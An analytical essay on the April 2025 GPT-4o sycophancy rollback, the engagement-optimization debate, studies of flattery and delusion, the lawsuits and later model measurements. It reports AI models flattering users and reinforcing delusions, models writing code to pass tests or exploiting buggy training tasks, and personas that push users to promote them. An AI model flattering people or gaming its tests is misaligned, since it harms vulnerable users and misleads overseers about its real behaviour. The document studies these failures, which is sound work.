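OpenAI conceded least on its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had been criticizing the company, was glad that it had written the post but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky". He doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. That is a good reason to read the conversation, but a weaker reason to reward a thumbs-up. The company later developed a use closer to the one Mowshowitz would allow. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models study users' responses to find faults that its tests had missed. OpenAI could do this and still use those responses as rewards.

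### Inevitable result or ordinary error

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days in November 2023, made the strongest claim against user feedback. VentureBeat reported that on 28 April he had called flattery "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and said the same thing was happening to Microsoft's Copilot. After OpenAI's second explanation, he gave his reasons in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted and mostly agreed with.

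Shear distinguished two ways training can go wrong. A model that learns too much by imitation copies the surface features of good answers without understanding their purpose, which only makes it ineffective. A model that gets too much reinforcement learning finds a shortcut to the reward. He thought this was no great problem when the reward comes from mathematics problems, where the shortcut yields answers that are technically correct but don't hold up. But when the reward comes from users, he said, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS" to get it.

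The contrast is useful, but "inevitable" is hard to defend. Whether agreement rises depends on which answers the reward favours, and a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs can keep a model from becoming more sycophantic in training while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. But the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only hint at what they believe. If a model learned to exploit the detector's mistakes, the problem Adler described would return.

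Lambert accepted that the thumbs reward had contributed to the flattery but disagreed about what this showed. Many well-respected people he knew in AI thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He thought they were attributing "to malice what was a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". People who train model behaviour at several AI companies had told him that retaining users "isn't remotely on their radar", and that they were busier with problems such as how permissive a model should be on sensitive topics. He thought the companies' real limitation was tuning a single default model for very different people. Many of their own staff also use custom prompts or other versions of the model, so they may not see what ordinary users see.

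This is better evidence about motives than anything Mowshowitz offered, although it rests on private conversations with people who have a stake in the answer. It addresses only part of Mowshowitz's charge, which does not depend on intent, and OpenAI did release the April model because users liked it. Lambert himself wrote that ChatGPT's biggest advantage is how widely people use it, and that OpenAI must protect that advantage.

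### Cheating models and the limits of understanding

Mowshowitz saw the flattery as one case of a wider problem with rewards. He returned to o3's fabrications and to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code just to pass the tests. One commentator guessed that Anthropic had given Sonnet tasks that were too hard for it without guarding against answers written to fit the test. Another claimed that o3's training tasks were full of bugs and heavily rewarded the model for exploiting them. Mowshowitz concluded from such accounts that a model rewarded for cheating in training will learn to cheat in general. This conflicts with Shear's view that cheating at mathematics does little harm.

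Mowshowitz thought the particular faults were avoidable. A company could let the model admit that it doesn't know, withhold some tests to check its work, and look for answers written to fit the test. But he expected prevention to become steadily harder, since a more capable model finds more loopholes and trains on more tasks. Invented figures illustrate the effect of adding tasks. If each task independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a loophole that the model can find, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent across 1,000 tasks and over 99 per cent across 5,000. The calculation supports his claim that developers will miss some loopholes. His forecast also requires that a few rewarded cheats among thousands of honest solutions would make a model dishonest in general, which the calculation does not show. A reader commenting under the post, not Mowshowitz, called the sequence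 of events a "classic recipe for AGI Doom", though some copies run the comment into the text.

John Pressman, a writer on language models whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, was less sure that anyone outside the companies could diagnose the failures. He argued that OpenAI's post did not contain enough detail to tell a botched release from an emergency, and that this ignorance was "a bigger problem than the behaviors themselves, at least for now". Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had said enough about its decision to launch to justify his verdict, but conceded that less was known about how the model came to flatter users.

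They also disagreed about how far a better understanding of training would help. Pressman held that the data and the reward already imply much of what a model will become, so a developer who thinks through the whole course of training should seldom be surprised by the result. He called this understanding "the Logos" and accused many people who worry about AI of considering only the end point of optimization and ignoring how a model develops along the way. Mowshowitz found the idea helpful and accepted some of the criticism. But he understood Pressman to believe, paraphrasing him in "approximate versions of words I would use", that such understanding alone could be enough even for extremely capable systems, and he was sure that it could not. The April update doesn't help to decide between them, because both thought that a company that understood its own training better would have avoided it.

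Mowshowitz saw some "good news" in the size of OpenAI's mistakes. Because the errors were basic, the company could fix them and still had many easy improvements to make. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since a model that flatters and makes things up is less useful to its customers. He was not confident that OpenAI or its rivals would learn the right lessons. If his earlier charge is correct, the commercial reason is weaker than he suggests, because it applies only to flattery that customers notice and dislike.

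## Evidence since May 2025 on the engagement argument

When Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of optimizing for engagement, the company had not explained how it judged ChatGPT's success. It did so on 4 August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left "having done what you came for", and that a shorter visit was often a sign of success. It also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

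This counts against Mowshowitz's charge if engagement means time spent, but supports it if engagement means return visits. But return visits could reflect either useful answers or flattering ones. OpenAI added that since the rollback it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say whether it still used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, the practice Mowshowitz most wanted it to give up.

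### GPT-4o's removal and return

Later that week OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Subscribers protested, and OpenAI restored the old model. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users wanted more time to move creative work to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that "complaints about losing 4o's sycophancy went viral". But in the second of his posts titled *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he treated the removal of GPT-4o as one of several mistakes in a botched launch. OpenAI had also imposed severe temporary usage limits, and the router, which selects the version of GPT-5 that answers a question, was broken. Many people found the new personality off-putting, and he thought GPT-5 was not noticeably more intelligent than GPT-4o for ordinary use.

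The protest is therefore mixed evidence that people reward flattery. Someone who misses a familiar tool, or its warmth, may not miss having their bad ideas praised. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* noted that people without delusions can also form strong bonds with a model. The protest is better evidence that customers' tastes influence what OpenAI builds. The company wrote that this feedback had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

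### An experiment on flattery and return visits

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) directly tested whether people prefer a model that takes their side. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse users' actions. On 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem, because a model guessing at random would also have sided with about half of the posters. But on general requests for advice, which were not selected this way, the models endorsed people's actions much more often than human advisers did.

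The tested version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, before the updates of March and April 2025. This fits Herbie Bradley's view that models had long flattered people, though more subtly.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the average rating from people who got the supportive model, relative to people who got the critical one.

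| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

This is good evidence for the first step of Mowshowitz's argument, that people reward pleasing answers whether or not the answers help them. The last row of the table also links flattery to return visits, a connection that he and Goedecke had mostly assumed.

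The comparison exaggerates the effect, however. In the live chats, the researchers compared the flattering model with one instructed to find the person's conduct "morally unacceptable". People might have liked a candid but fair-minded model nearly as much as the flattering one. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the supportive model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, which supports Mowshowitz's fear that people will miss flattery subtler than GPT-4o's. The experiments can't show whether people would still choose a model they knew was flattering them, because participants learned of the manipulation only afterwards.

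Cheng and colleagues published a fuller version in *Science* in March 2026, with a third experiment on 801 people. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, which made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A friendly, human-like tone had made no significant difference either. So the harm seems to come from the endorsement rather than the tone, and a company could presumably remove the endorsement while keeping the warm tone.

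### Delusions and OpenAI's October changes

Mowshowitz cited reports of users' delusions in his post of 5 May and returned to the subject in *AI Craziness Notes*, after GPT-5 came out. There he described Adele Lopez's analysis of chatbot personas that persuade users to promote them, for example by founding online communities or campaigning for AI rights. She found that GPT-4o was the most effective model at starting and sustaining such personas. The pattern had been far less common before the update of 27 March 2025, and a memory feature added on 10 April contributed to it. Both changes preceded the update that OpenAI withdrew. Mowshowitz thought nobody had planned this and that it arose from how people and models interact and from which personas spread best.

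He also reported an experiment by Tim Hua, who had one language model play distressed people losing touch with reality and recorded how other models responded. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was by far the worst. GPT-4o went along with the user slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and GPT-5 was a notable improvement. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had cut corners and did not much care about the problem. If he is right, neglect can produce the same behaviour as the pursuit of engagement, so a model's agreeableness is weak evidence of its maker's aims.

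In late October OpenAI changed the Model Spec and its models to improve answers to people in distress. In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Mowshowitz called the changes "clearly progress" but doubted OpenAI's figures. He named GPT-4o "the biggest problem source" and recalled that users had hated OpenAI's attempts to retire it and, later, to send its sensitive conversations to GPT-5.

OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of users expressed suicidal thoughts in a given week. Mowshowitz thought this far too low, since about 5 per cent of people have such thoughts in a year. But the two rates cover different periods, and if each of those people had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.1 per cent of people would have them in any given week, which is less than OpenAI counted. His objection holds only if the thoughts usually persist for many weeks, as he said they often do.

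His doubts about the tests are better supported. On OpenAI's automated test for emotional reliance, the share of answers that followed its rules rose from 50 to 97 per cent, so failures fell by 94 per cent. Experts who judged the answers found only 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones. Such a gap would be expected if training had improved the test score more than the behaviour, the risk Steven Adler had described in May.

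Mowshowitz did not want companies to respond by making their models cold. In the same post he criticized Anthropic for instructing Claude to keep a professional emotional distance and to treat remarks like "talking to you helps" as signs of dependency. He thought this would spoil harmless conversations with a model already among the least sycophantic.

### How OpenAI chose the April model

The most direct evidence on the launch comes from a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

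In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial among colleagues who saw no reason to care how much people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant terms. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the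 sycophancy, but OpenAI launched HH anyway.

This account supports two of Mowshowitz's claims. OpenAI chose which model to release partly based on return visits, which fits his charge that it optimized for engagement. His accusation that OpenAI ignored experts who raised the alarm also looks fairer than it did in May, when OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Choosing the best of several versions also selects more strongly than deciding whether to release a single one. In the earlier toy calculation, helpfulness affected retention twice as much as flattery did, and releasing every update that raised retention added 0.36 units of flattery per release on average. If a company picks the version with the highest retention from five, the average gain is

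1/√5 × 1.163 ≈ 0.52

where 1.163 is the expected value of the largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The company gets more helpfulness as well, about 1.04 units instead of 0.71, so the choice looks even better on its own figures.

The investigation gives less support to the idea that OpenAI trained the model to bring people back. OpenAI's teams traced the fault in HH to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, which is a measure of approval, not retention. The article also doesn't report how much more often people returned to HH, or whether OpenAI would have launched it on users' preferences alone. Nathan Lambert's contacts, who said they were not considering retention, could therefore have been right about the people who train models, even though the product team was watching it closely.

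The rollback was less complete than it appeared. OpenAI returned to GG, the late-March version, which was one of the updates Altman had called "too sycophant-y". It did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This removed the crudest flattery, but the restored default model still flattered users.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Mowshowitz expected this kind of incentive to outlast the apology, although a company can also increase usage by making its product more useful.

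### Crises and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases show that the model encouraged some people's delusions, but they don't show how often this happened or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so some would have had crises while using it even if it had no effect on them.

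OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That figure does not show what caused the symptoms either. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

OpenAI had some warning from an earlier study, in which it and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or troubled people use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed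 for months. OpenAI introduced such reminders on 4 August, the day it published its statement about engagement.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed a wrongful-death suit that August. A newspaper reported that ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, described GPT-4o as central to several suits over self-harm, delusions and "AI psychosis". The plaintiffs' claims about the model's role remain allegations.

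Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the April update cannot have started the problem. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Craziness Notes* that OpenAI "should have to answer for what happened with Adam Raine". But he would have been very surprised if chatbots made things worse overall for people who talk to them about suicide, since most such conversations start with repeated advice to seek help. He therefore opposed a proposal to cut off all such conversations. The evidence of harm supports his warning that flattery can be dangerous, but most of it concerns long conversations and versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI did not withdraw in April.

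### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Silberling noted that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building substitutes. Mowshowitz briefly noted the decision in *AI #155*, writing that OpenAI was "finally" getting rid of the model and that its few remaining users were "very vocal".

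The 0.1 per cent figure is weak evidence against the idea that most people, given the choice, would seek out the most flattering model, because few people change a default setting and OpenAI had by then made the newer models warmer. It suggests a small group with a strong attachment, while Cheng and colleagues found a mild preference across a broad group. A company that watches average return rates would respond mainly to the mild preference.

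### Measurements of later models

Independent researchers confirmed that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model, Kimi K2, played the user. They gave both models the same 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, once through ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and once through the API, which software developers use. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

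In the chat interface, GPT-5 showed about two thirds less harmful behaviour than GPT-4o, weighted by severity. This is close to the 69 and 75 per cent falls in sycophancy that OpenAI had reported. The measures differ, but their agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI had improved only the score it trained on. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it disagreed. But it responded better as conversations went on, suggesting outside help more often towards the end, whereas GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined.

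In the tests, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, and suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. OpenAI's practice of sending sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 might explain part of that gap, since GPT-5 may have written some of the better replies. When GPT-5 was tested through the API in August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was far more common. An outside test can therefore go out of date quickly, which makes it hard to check a company's promise to correct a fault.

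Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and their two human graders agreed only moderately. They also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which may contribute to sycophancy. Even so, the study weakens the strongest reading of Mowshowitz's forecast, that models would keep getting worse as long as companies trained them this way. It is consistent with his worry about subtler flattery, because GPT-5 still flattered users while doing less obvious harm.

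Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. It also found sycophancy in 18 per cent of conversations where people objected to Claude's answers, compared with 9 per cent where they did not.

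Anthropic then built training exercises from the ways people push back in conversations about relationships. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions and also improved on other subjects. Because much else changes between versions, Anthropic could not say how much of the gain came from the new exercises. It also used its own model as the grader, and its rates are not comparable with those for ChatGPT.

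The test conversations came from people who had pressed Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Choosing test conversations this way is close to the only use of ratings that Mowshowitz would allow, although Anthropic did not say whether it also used the ratings as rewards. In one conversation, a user wanted praise for their writing and then asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it, much as Josh Whiton had asked GPT-4o a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively. Claude Mythos Preview declined to give an estimate, explaining it did not have enough information to judge.
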